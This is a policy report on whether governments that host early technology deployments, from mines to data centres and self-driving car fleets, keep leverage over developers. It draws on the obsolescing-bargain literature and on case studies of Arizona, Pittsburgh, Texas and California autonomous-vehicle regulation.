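# Does Hosting Early AI Deployments Give Governments Lasting Leverage over Developers?

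## How hosting a technology could give a government power over the firm

Governments compete to attract new technologies. Arizona competed for self-driving cars, Virginia for data centres, and Malta for cryptocurrency firms. The United Kingdom tried to attract firms with a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules. Governments usually want jobs and tax revenue, but one that welcomes a technology early often also expects a say in how it develops.

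A *host* is the national, state or local government of the place where a firm tests, deploys or builds. The *home state* is the government whose law governs the developer or its key suppliers. When an American company builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates is the host and the United States is the home state. *Leverage* is a host's ability to make a firm accept terms it would otherwise refuse. It is *lasting* if the host can still use it years after the firm arrived, including after a change of government or a dispute.

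Artificial intelligence has raised the sums at stake. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at some $670 billion. They also make the strongest current case that hosting brings political benefits. They argue that a government can more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has invested in facilities in its country than with one that sells from abroad.

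The rival view is that a host that attracts firms with light rules gets firms that care about light rules. Some will leave when the rules tighten, while others will stay and gain enough customers, employees and political allies to shape the rules themselves. Both views have a long history in research on multinational companies, which began with studies of mines and oil fields.

### The obsolescing bargain

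Raymond Vernon, who ran Harvard's research project on multinational enterprises, described the first view in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He called it the *obsolescing bargain*. The idea came out of work on natural resources, as Eden recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000).

A government that has copper but lacks the capital and skill to mine it offers generous terms to a mining company that can choose among several countries. The company then builds shafts and railways, and most of what it spends becomes a *sunk cost*, which it cannot recover by leaving. Bargaining power now shifts to the government. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets as turning into hostages. The government also tends to become less satisfied with the deal over time, particularly if the mine earns more than anyone expected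 and the profits flow abroad. Meanwhile, local firms learn the trade and could perhaps take over. So the government asks for more, beginning with higher taxes and, in the extreme case, ending with expropriation.

American states and counties bidding for data centres are now at the stage when hosts are eager for investment. According to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*, site selection is often secretive and sets localities against one another, and the fear of missing out weakens their bargaining position. Officials negotiate power, permits and tax relief in a hurry and add community benefits at the end. Vernon expected the host in this kind of contest to begin asking "What have you done for me lately?" once the plant was built (Eden quotes the phrase from Vernon's last book).

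The bargain involves what economists call a *hold-up problem*. One party must make an investment that has little value outside the relationship, and the other can reopen the deal after the money is spent. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models this as two rounds of bargaining in which each side gets what it would have if talks failed, plus half of the remaining gain.

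In a hypothetical example, a mine costs $100 million to build and will yield $200 million. If talks fail before construction, both sides get nothing, so they agree to split the $100 million net gain evenly. The company recovers its costs, and each side gains $50 million. Once the mine is built, the host reopens the talks. If they fail this time, the company gets nothing, while the host keeps a mine worth perhaps $100 million to it, because it is less skilled at running one. The two sides therefore split only the remaining $100 million, which leaves the host with $150 million and the company with $50 million, half of what it spent. A company that foresees this will not build the mine, which also hurts the host.

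A host government may come to want better terms even if it agreed to the original ones in good faith. In the same model, a poor country needs the foreign company badly and rationally accepts a small share. As the country develops, it needs the company less, and a deal that was the best available looks too generous a decade later. Both sides can foresee this, so companies ask for a *stabilisation promise*, which is a law, contract or treaty that commits the host not to worsen the terms for a set period. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal report that these periods typically run from 20 to 60 years in mining. Mongolia's very liberal 1997 minerals law provided for such agreements, and in 2006 the country introduced a windfall profits tax.

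*Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) tested the theory on foreign manufacturers in India, using data on individual firms over the fifteen years after the country passed restrictive legislation. (The best-known law of the period, the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973, pushed foreign owners to cut their stakes to 40 per cent.) It found that the bargain did obsolesce, and that American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones. The factors that helped a firm in a single negotiation differed from those that protected it over many years. Over the long run, large investments and advanced technology helped firms keep their ownership.

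The result on size is hard to square with the theory, under which the firm with the most invested in fixed assets should be the easiest to pressure. A large investor may have had more to offer. Ownership is also an imperfect measure of who won, since some firms gave up equity in exchange for government benefits, which Vachani's study took into account. The Indian case does show that a determined government can worsen the terms for companies already established in the country, even in manufacturing, where most scholars expected the theory to fail.

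### Why many bargains hold

That expectation rested on manufacturers' mobility. Factories are usually smaller than mines and easier to move, and a manufacturer's most valuable asset is often knowledge, which a government cannot seize along with the building. Eden and colleagues review several studies that support this view. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers, especially in high technology, mostly kept their ownership shares. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they were seeking access to its market. The carmakers gained power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. Canada's government also lost power over oil companies under its National Energy Program of the 1980s, as they moved their rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and enlisted the American government's support.

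Even mining companies could sometimes protect themselves against a host government. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no such alliances, received no compensation.

Another objection is that treaties now constrain the host. Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, have multiplied since the 1980s, and they let a company take its complaint outside the host's courts. Vernon thought these treaties fragile and easy to breach. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal consider them stronger than ordinary contracts, but note that expropriations still happen and that no court in New York or London can impose a heavy penalty on a sovereign state. The treaties are irrelevant to much of the technology industry anyway, because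 they protect only foreign investors. A Californian company testing cars in Arizona, for example, has to rely on contracts, state law or the federal constitution.

Eden and colleagues conclude that Vernon's model describes a real but rare case of a broader one, the *political bargaining model*. They still analyse each side's goals, resources and constraints, as Vernon did, but drop the assumption that power must shift towards the host. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, often for a whole industry at once, and their aims may overlap. The result also depends on earlier deals and on rival firms, campaign groups, the home state and international bodies. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) illustrates this with Canada's car industry. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated the industry since the 1920s and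 had become, for political purposes, domestic firms. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants there in the 1980s, Canada had to negotiate with the newcomers and the established firms together.

The broader model fits the evidence better, but it allows power to move either way depending on goals, resources and constraints, so it predicts little until someone measures them. The most important thing to measure is what the firm would lose by leaving.

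### When a firm stays

A firm that faces new terms can bear them or go elsewhere. It stays if:

**cost of the new terms ≤ (value of operating here − value of operating at the next-best site) + cost of moving**

The two values cover the remaining years of operation. The cost of moving includes new construction, transport, new permits and revenue lost during the move, minus the proceeds from anything the firm can sell. The calculation excludes money already spent, which matters only because a firm that leaves must repeat the spending elsewhere.

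Suppose a company is testing fifty self-driving cars in a city and plans to continue for two years. The figures here and in the table are invented. Good weather and nearby engineers make the city worth $2 million more to the company than its second choice. Moving the cars, renting a depot and mapping new streets would cost another $2 million, so leaving would cost the company $4 million in total. If the state asks for detailed crash reports that cost $1 million, the company will comply. If the state demands a safety driver in every car, at $50,000 per car per year, the company will leave, because the drivers would cost $5 million over two years.

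| Invented figures, $ million | Test fleet | Data centre, not yet built | Data centre, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra value of this site over the next-best | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of moving | 2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Most the new terms can cost before the firm leaves | 4 | 100 | 1,100 |

Moving the finished data centre would cost $1 billion: $900 million for a new building with its power supply, plus $250 million for shipping the servers and revenue lost during the move, less $150 million from selling the old site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state tax incentives costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $338 million over its life. If the state withdrew its incentives before construction, the loss would far exceed the site's advantage, and the company would build elsewhere. If the state withdrew them after construction, the company would stay and pay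 the extra tax, because moving would cost more. This difference illustrates Vernon's argument.

Real site advantages may well be small. In the Carnegie model, the Emirates ranks best of ten countries, yet its advantage over the United States is about 3.5 per cent of a data centre's value, or roughly $350 million on $10 billion, before any allowance for the recent war in the region. Two neighbouring American counties presumably differ by much less. An eager host can, however, offer speed. A year's delay costs the same data centre around $550 million, well above the tax incentives, so a government that can shorten the wait for permits and power can ask for a lot in return. It has to do so before it issues the permits, because afterwards only the conditions written into them still bind the firm.

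A data centre is also less tied to its site than a mine. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the capital cost, and operators replace them every three to six years. Each replacement weakens the host's leverage, because the firm is buying new machines anyway and can install them elsewhere. In the invented example, the firm then avoids the $250 million cost of moving servers, so the limit on what the host can take falls from $1,100 million to $850 million, or lower if the building has aged. However costly the move, the host cannot take more than the site is still worth, because the firm would close it instead.

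A firm's plans to grow can change this result in two ways. First, the firm may need the host's permission to expand. Suppose the testing company hopes to carry paying passengers in the same city, and that this business would be worth $50 million more there than in the next-best place. Its limit rises from $4 million to $54 million, so it will now accept the safety drivers. A host that grants permission in stages therefore keeps leverage over a firm that has built almost nothing there. Second, growth can weaken the host's leverage, because a firm that is free to put its next project elsewhere has a credible *exit threat* even if its existing site could never move. The Canadian oil companies used this threat when they cancelled new investments.

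The other complication is that the host also depends on the firm. The inequality gives the most a firm would bear, but a government may not risk demanding that much. For example, a county might collect $60 million a year from a data centre and want $10 million more. It would gain $10 million if the company stayed and lose $60 million if it left, so the demand is worth making only if the county puts the chance of departure below one in seven. The company knows what moving would cost and the county has to guess, so an empty threat to leave can work. The county's dependence also grows over time, because after ten years it will have hired teachers and issued bonds that rely on the revenue.

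### Firms that change their hosts

A firm threatened with worse terms can also try to change the government's position or replace the government, and the hold-up problem gives it good reason to. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal write that a mining company can back friendly politicians, pay bribes, or ask its home state and international lenders to pressure the host. They call the evidence for these practices anecdotal.

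*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. It need not involve bribes. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a form that arises between countries, in which companies share the gains from lax rules with the country that offers them. In their example, technology companies settled in Ireland, hired local people at high salaries and raised exports. This gave Ireland more and more reason to keep taxes and regulation low, while other members of the European Union bore part of the cost. In this account, hosting creates a lasting tie that leads the host to favor the firm.

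*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes a bolder strategy, in which a company enters a business knowing that the law stands in its way and makes changing that law a central part of its plan. These regulatory entrepreneurs start in a legal grey area, grow until they are "too big to ban", and then mobilise their users to put pressure on officials. Ordinary corporate lobbying, by contrast, protects a business that is already legal and profitable, usually out of public view. When New York's mayor proposed limits on Uber in 2015, the company's app helped users send city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company gave its customers the responsible official's contact details and hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transport secretary had told the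 department to leave the drivers alone.

Such firms prefer to work on states and cities, because change there is faster and cheaper than at the national level and they can start with the friendliest governments. When Portland resisted Uber, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in the suburbs, until Portland's mayor felt surrounded. A firm can use an early host's welcome to help persuade the next government, and that may be worth more to the firm than anything the host can later take away.

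Barry and Pollman count Google's self-driving cars as regulatory entrepreneurship, because the company entered the business intending to persuade states to open their roads to them. But the strategy needs people who would miss the product, and a test fleet has hardly any of them, unlike a robotaxi service with many regular riders. A data centre serves people who mostly live elsewhere, so its local supporters are likely to be landowners, building workers and the county treasurer. Firms are also much more careful where executives can go to prison for a violation, as with unlicensed money transfer in some American states. The strategy can also fail, as it did for a group in Ohio that spent over $20 million on a marijuana initiative and lost. Barry and Pollman work from prominent cases, which show that the method can beat entrenched opponents but not how often it does.

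### Influence at home and influence everywhere

A host government can have strong control over a building but no influence over what its owner does in other countries. Taxes, power use and road safety concern the local operation, but how a developer trains an AI system, what tests it runs before release and what it sells abroad are decisions for the whole company.

The inequality shows why the step from one to the other is hard. In the invented example, the developer would accept new terms costing up to $1,100 million to keep its data centre. If the host demanded that it hold back every new model worldwide for three months, at a cost of $3,000 million, the developer would refuse, because the cost would fall on its global business while the limit would still depend on one building. If the host instead asked it to publish the results of a safety test, for $5 million, the developer might well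 agree. Hosting can therefore secure changes in a developer's general conduct that cost the developer little. Expensive changes need some other source of power, such as control over access to a very large market, which a government can have without hosting anything.

Ownership and geography can limit a host government's leverage. Data centres often belong to a cloud provider rather than the developer, so the government may be putting pressure on the wrong firm. Developers can also split their work between countries. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then offered the service to readers in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues use the case to show how easily a digital business, unlike a firm with large physical assets, can avoid a rule by moving one step of production. They add that such evasion is fairly rare, partly because governments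 can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more hopeful about hosts. They forecast that countries supplying the infrastructure for training and running AI will have "a substantial say" over which safety evaluations developers must carry out, although the home states of the leading developers come first. They compare a bloc of such countries to OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, and argue that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could let them do real damage if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. They also give reasons for caution. Hosts do not automatically control the models trained on their soil, their data centres run on foreign chips, and a model that stops receiving updates from its developer soon falls behind. A host that switched off its computing power would also lose the revenue and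 services it had wanted from hosting.

Four questions help to tell lasting leverage from the mere hope of it in any particular case:

1. What would the firm have lost by leaving? The answer has to refer to the moment of the dispute, since a firm with everything to lose in one year may have had nothing to lose three years earlier.
2. What power did the host keep? A permit that it can suspend is worth more than goodwill, and a stabilisation promise, or a higher level of government that bars local rules, can leave it with very little.
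3. Did the host later use that power? An untested power may be a strong deterrent or an empty one, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.
4. Did the firm comply, leave or get the rules changed? If it complied, it matters whether it changed only its local operation or also the way it builds and releases its systems everywhere.

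## Arizona, Pittsburgh and Texas: testing self-driving cars with few conditions

A fleet of test cars is easier to move than most technology projects. In December 2016, after a dispute over a $150 permit, the ride-hailing company Uber moved its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona, which required no permit. Arizona, Pittsburgh and Texas all let companies test on their roads while asking for very little, though each of them, or the state government above it, later had reason to ask for more.

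### Uber leaves San Francisco

California adopted its first rules for testing autonomous vehicles in 2014. By late 2016, twenty companies held the state's permit and were testing more than 130 cars. Applicants paid $150 and showed proof of insurance, according to IT Pro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). Permit holders had to report every crash and every time a person took over from the software, and the state published the reports. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010, according to an Associated Press story carried by WHDH.

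On Wednesday 14 December, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco without the permit. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its Volvos didn't meet this definition because someone in the driver's seat was always monitoring them. Within hours, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened legal action. Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported that Uber refused again on Friday. Meanwhile, a video circulated of one of the cars driving through a red light outside the Museum of Modern Art.

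After a week of failed talks, the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* took the department's decision to revoke registrations rather than seek a court injunction as a sign that it doubted its legal case. The department also invited Uber to apply for a permit, which it said could take less than 72 hours, but Uber declined. KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona* reported that Uber announced the move to Arizona less than 24 hours after the shutdown. The cars travelled on a truck from Otto, Uber's trucking subsidiary.

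The fee and the paperwork were trivial for a company that had lost an estimated $800 million in the previous quarter. Public reporting was probably the larger burden, because Pittsburgh, where Uber had offered self-driving rides since September, required no information about crashes. But Uber could avoid these terms with just a day's trucking and a few weeks without tests. It had worked with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015 and, as CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* reported, citing the governor's office, already ran a self-driving programme in the state. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, therefore thought it unclear whether the dispute had caused the move or Uber had planned it anyway, and the company would not comment. The episode is better evidence that a test fleet can move easily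 than that the dispute caused this move.

California kept its rule and lost Uber's 16 cars for only one winter. Uber obtained a state permit in March 2017, when there were at least 23 other permit holders (Fortune, 2017). It wanted to test near its headquarters and many of its engineers in San Francisco.

### Arizona's welcome and the Tempe crash

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been helping Uber since taking office in 2015. He told a state agency to stop citing Uber's drivers under the taxi laws, and he pushed through a law legalising ride-hailing that his predecessor had vetoed. In August 2015 he issued an executive order on self-driving cars. IEEE Spectrum reported that he unveiled it at a joint press conference with Uber. The Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* says the order directed state agencies to support testing. The order did not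 require an application or any reports.

Arizona created an oversight committee, but its first meeting was not due until a year later, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) announcement *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016). An article published by Voice Media Group found records of one or perhaps two meetings and little other activity. ADOT presented the lack of rules as an attraction. When Uber's cars were on their way, its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) called the state ideal partly because there were "no special permits or licensing required".

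According to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*, emails made public in March 2018 show that Ducey's staff set up meetings for Uber, directed its executives to Phoenix officials who could lift an airport ban, and had the governor's office tweet the company's suggested message about a food delivery service. Uber offered a senior aide the use of its San Francisco offices, but the aide did not take up the offer. The Guardian alleged that the two sides had arranged for Uber to test in secret from August 2016. 12 News, a Phoenix station, traced that claim largely to a single email from an Uber executive, and the governor's spokesman called it "100 percent false". The emails contain no evidence of a bribe, but they show the governor's office advocating for a company whose safety it was supposed to oversee. This is close to regulatory capture, although Arizona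 had hardly any regulation of self-driving cars.

On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and about five months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining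 operator was looking down, away from the road.

Arizona had no application process in which an official could have asked about the crew, the disabled brakes and the one-second delay, so Uber never had to explain these choices to anyone in the state government. AZPM, a public broadcaster in Tucson, reported that the board listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey directed the transport department to suspend Uber's testing. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber had already halted its tests in every city on 19 March, so the suspension took no cars off the road, but it meant Uber could no longer decide for itself when to resume testing in Arizona. In May the company permanently closed its Arizona operation and told about 300 workers they would lose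 their jobs, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Uber puts brakes on self-driving car operation in Arizona*. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber would not return to the state, regardless of what the federal inquiry found.

By the time Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, and set up a separate safety department. These changes followed from the death, Uber's internal and external reviews, and meetings with federal investigators. A host that could bring about such changes would have influence well beyond its own roads, but Arizona had used its one strong measure to exclude the company and had nothing left to withhold once Uber had gone.

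The state did not change its rules for other developers either. The board observed in 2019 that they could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had at the time of the crash. It recommended that the state require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review applications before granting permits. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for the board's recommendations to Uber and to an association of state motor vehicle officials, but none for its two recommendations to Arizona.

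### Waymo's long stay near Phoenix

Waymo began testing in Chandler, another Phoenix suburb, in 2016 and never left. In early 2018 it received an Arizona permit to run a ride service, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public. By then it had depots, trained staff and regular passengers in the area. It has since added a factory in Mesa, where it and the manufacturer Magna fit vehicles with sensors. Leaving would cost Waymo far more today than it cost Uber in 2018.

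Arizona wrote its light rules into law and limited its own power to interfere, although Vernon's obsolescing bargain suggests that the state would raise its demands as this investment grew. *HB 2813*, a 2021 bill that replaced the governor's executive order, passed the state House 59–0 and the Senate 26–1.

The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* describes the two documents that a company files under that law to run cars without a driver. One is a plan for how police should deal with the vehicles. In the other, the company acknowledges that each car meets any applicable federal standards, can obey traffic law, can bring itself to a safe state if the software fails, and is registered and insured. The company also accepts that it can receive traffic tickets. It does not have to wait for the state's approval, but if it fails to file, the transport department can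 immediately order its cars off the road.

In exchange, the state barred cities and counties from taxing self-driving vehicles or adding requirements of their own, except at airports. This is *pre-emption*, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making rules. Phoenix owns the region's main airport, so the exception left it with one valuable permission to grant. The companies also no longer have to fit mirrors, windscreen wipers or windscreens to cars that no human can drive.

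Arizona's power to suspend for safety reasons survived in a slower form. Justia's *§ 28-9708* (2025), a published copy of the enforcement section, sets out the only procedure that the transport department may use for most self-driving cars:

1. The department needs evidence that a vehicle is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people. It can then request information, and must give the company reasonable time to reply.
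2. If it still considers the vehicle unsafe after studying the reply, it can send a notice of intent to suspend or restrict it, with its reasons and a deadline.
3. The company can avoid the suspension by certifying that it has fixed the problem. The department can proceed only if the certification does not arrive or turns out to be inaccurate.
4. A company that disputes the finding has ten days to request a hearing, which must take place within sixty days, and it can then go to court.

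In 2018 the governor could act with just a letter. A company with a large business in the state has good reason to want protection from such orders, which a governor could also use to punish a critic or help a rival. But the protection makes the state slower to act, and the term "mechanical condition" is a poor fit for a technology whose most serious faults are likely to be in the software.

A later legislature can still change the law. The Arizona Senate's *SB 1417* (2026), introduced by Senator Bolick, would require operators to show that their cars can deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, and to record data around incidents for police and regulators, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *Arizona Senate Bill SB1417* (2026). These requirements are close to the application the federal board recommended in 2019. In early February, FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *SB 1417* (2026)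 showed two readings on consecutive days in January and no votes.

Governments other than Arizona's have prompted the largest changes in how Waymo operates in Phoenix. After two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck there in December 2023, the company recalled the software in its entire fleet under federal safety law. In November 2026 it stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets after California regulators acted (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). Arizona has had less influence partly because, under the usual constitutional division of powers, the federal government sets standards for how manufacturers build vehicles, while states regulate how people operate them on the road. Even if Arizona had been stricter, it would have had limited authority over the cars' design.

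### Pittsburgh's unwritten bargain

Pittsburgh had robotics expertise that Uber could not move as easily as its cars. In 2015 the company hired about 40 researchers from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University and built its self-driving headquarters in the city. Bill Peduto, the mayor, welcomed the public trial in September 2016 and spoke of rolling out the red carpet instead of red tape. He hoped for free rides, jobs in a struggling neighbourhood near Uber's test track, and the company's help with the city's bid for a $50 million federal transport grant.

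No contract bound Uber to any of this. The company began to charge for the rides and did not give the grant bid the support Peduto had expected, and by the spring of 2017 the neighbourhood jobs had not appeared. Peduto also objected to Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, joining President Trump's business advisory council. Peduto's opponents in that year's mayoral primary attacked him for securing so little in writing. The city had few legal remedies, because the state writes the vehicle code and Pennsylvania then had no guidance on testing self-driving cars.

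The mayor tried again after the Tempe crash. When Uber announced in May 2018 that it planned to resume testing in Pittsburgh, he complained that he had learned of it from social media. He wanted Uber to wait until the federal investigation was finished and to limit its self-driving cars to 25 miles per hour. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop near its headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour, but it did not wait for the investigation, which took nearly another year. It is hard to say how much of this caution was due to the mayor, since Uber had its own reasons to be careful and a new state policy also treated 25 miles per hour as a threshold.

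Pennsylvania's policy is the most encouraging case for hosts in this group. Its transport department introduced testing permits in July 2018, and members of the task force behind them told the federal board that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their work. Applicants had to meet twelve criteria, including some on driver training and data recording. To test above 25 miles per hour, they needed either a second person in the front or extra training for a lone operator. The permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied, including Uber. The department asked each of them for more documents or explanations before approving its application.

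Companies accepted these terms partly because the permit was useful to them. The department described it as a stamp of approval, which must have helped the industry a few months after a death. The terms also imposed little burden, and Uber would otherwise have had to move its tests away from the engineers who depended on them. In 2022 Pennsylvania went further and passed a law that allowed cars with no one inside but required a state certificate to run them. By then Uber had sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer with a large presence in Pittsburgh. The engineers had given the city a more lasting tie to the industry than its good relationship with Uber had.

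### Texas: pre-emption first, authorisation later

Texas removed its cities from the bargaining early. In May 2016 voters in Austin kept a city rule that required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies stopped service in the city. Within about thirteen months they had got the state legislature to replace local ride-hailing rules with statewide ones and had returned to Austin.

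The same legislature passed Senate Bill 2205, which barred cities from regulating how self-driving cars operate, as the other law had done for ride-hailing. It also barred state agencies from regulating their operation. A car could run without a driver, and without anyone applying for permission, if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, complied with federal standards, and was registered and insured.

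In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off, but it had no power to require this, and Waymo declined. That December, Waymo issued a software recall for its entire fleet, after the federal vehicle safety regulator had opened an investigation.

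By then the Texas state government had started to take back some control. Senate Bill 2807, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to hold an authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. They must certify that their vehicles meet the legal requirements and tell police and firefighters how to handle the vehicles. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but cities still cannot regulate them.

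Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin two days after the signing, with an employee in the passenger seat, although a group of Democratic legislators had asked it to wait until the law took effect in September. The requirement did not apply until late May 2026 because the department first had to write its rules. By then, Tesla and Waymo were running ride services in Austin, and Aurora was hauling freight by self-driving truck between Dallas and Houston. Texas was therefore setting terms for companies that already had customers and depots to protect, unlike California, which had been dealing with Uber's 16 test cars.

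The new terms did not drive companies away, and Waymo announced services in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in the months after the signing. This is only weak evidence that the state has strong leverage, because the terms require little that a careful company would not do anyway, and the market is very large. The state gains more leverage from being able to withdraw an authorisation than from the certification that comes with it. How much more will depend on whether officials are prepared to suspend a company with thousands of regular riders, who would quickly notice.

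### Whether an open door can close

These cases suggest that a permissive host can add conditions later without losing firms, provided the conditions are modest. Pennsylvania, Arizona and Texas all did so, and the companies filed the required paperwork. Even stricter rules did not drive all companies out of California, where they had other reasons to be. California had approved 62 testing permits by January 2019, while only 16 developers nationwide had sent the federal government a voluntary safety report by the end of that year. Uber twice left a state, each time after an order that took its cars off the road or kept them off, and each time it had a test site elsewhere.

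Supporters of Arizona's permissive approach can reasonably answer the charge that the state gave too much away. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group in Phoenix, credits the approach with making Arizona a national leader and counts 13 companies that have obtained permission to test or operate there. Arizona would not otherwise have had the 300 jobs that Uber cut, and Waymo's jobs have lasted. The climate also helped, as ADOT acknowledged in 2016, and so did the well-kept roads. The state also gained experience. Its police had a protocol for driverless cars by May 2018, and legislators could examine several years of local operation before they wrote a statute.

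The suspension of Uber is the best argument that a state can keep leverage while setting few conditions. Ducey needed no hearing or new law, and he could stop one company while its competitors carried on. A state with detailed rules might have taken months. But a power that works only after someone has died is a poor substitute for questioning a company before it tests, and Arizona has since made that power slower to use.

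The state's best chance to ask that question came on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. The companies then wanted clear permission to run cars with nobody inside, which any commercial service would depend on. Ducey's second executive order gave them that permission in return for a written statement, due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the transport department had no process for checking whether the statement was true. Arizona could have required crash reports or an outside safety review as well. Waymo might have launched elsewhere in response, but it had few alternatives in early 2018 because California offered no permits for driverless testing until that April and Pennsylvania still required a driver in the car.

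That advantage has since shrunk, because many more states now admit driverless vehicles. The debate is now about heavy trucks, where companies again need permission for a valuable next step. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and even lawsuits as the trucks go from testing to regular use. Legislators will find it easier to obtain conditions before freight companies have rebuilt their routes around the trucks, because a refusal would then do little harm to the state and a great deal to the developer.

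## California: self-driving permits that the state can restrict or withdraw

California did not allow driverless heavy trucks on its roads until April 2026. Its new rules require each developer to test for 500,000 miles with a person at the wheel and another 500,000 without one before operating commercially. The state has regulated self-driving cars in much the same way since 2014, granting permission in stages and keeping the power to withdraw it at each stage. It has used that power against two of the industry's leaders, Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary) in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026.

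### Four permits from two agencies

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether self-driving cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a developer may sell rides in them. A driverless taxi service must obtain four permits.

| Permit | Agency | Main requirements | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | $5 million of insurance; trained test drivers with good records | Test with a person in the driver's seat |
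| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a driver; a link to remote staff; a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | Test with nobody in the driver's seat |
| Deployment | DMV | 50,000 driverless test miles; a safety case | Open the cars to the public |
| Driverless passenger service | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit; insurance; a passenger safety plan | Charge for rides |

The CPUC also issues lesser permits for free pilot rides and for paid rides with a safety driver on board. The mileage thresholds come from new rules that the DMV drafted in August 2024, formally proposed in April 2025 and adopted a year later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls these rules the most comprehensive in the nation.

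A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and daily operation are safe. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can ask outside experts to review the safety case, and approves the application only if satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Arizona, by contrast, accepts the company's own statement.

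A deployment permit covers only the areas, types of road, speeds, hours and car models that the company listed in its application. To add a city, a new kind of road or a new model, the company must apply again with an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. If the change affects passengers, the CPUC must then approve a revised safety plan. The DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion in November 2025. The CPUC approved it almost nine months later, in August 2026, after asking for more detail about children riding alone and about what happens to passengers when the service breaks down.

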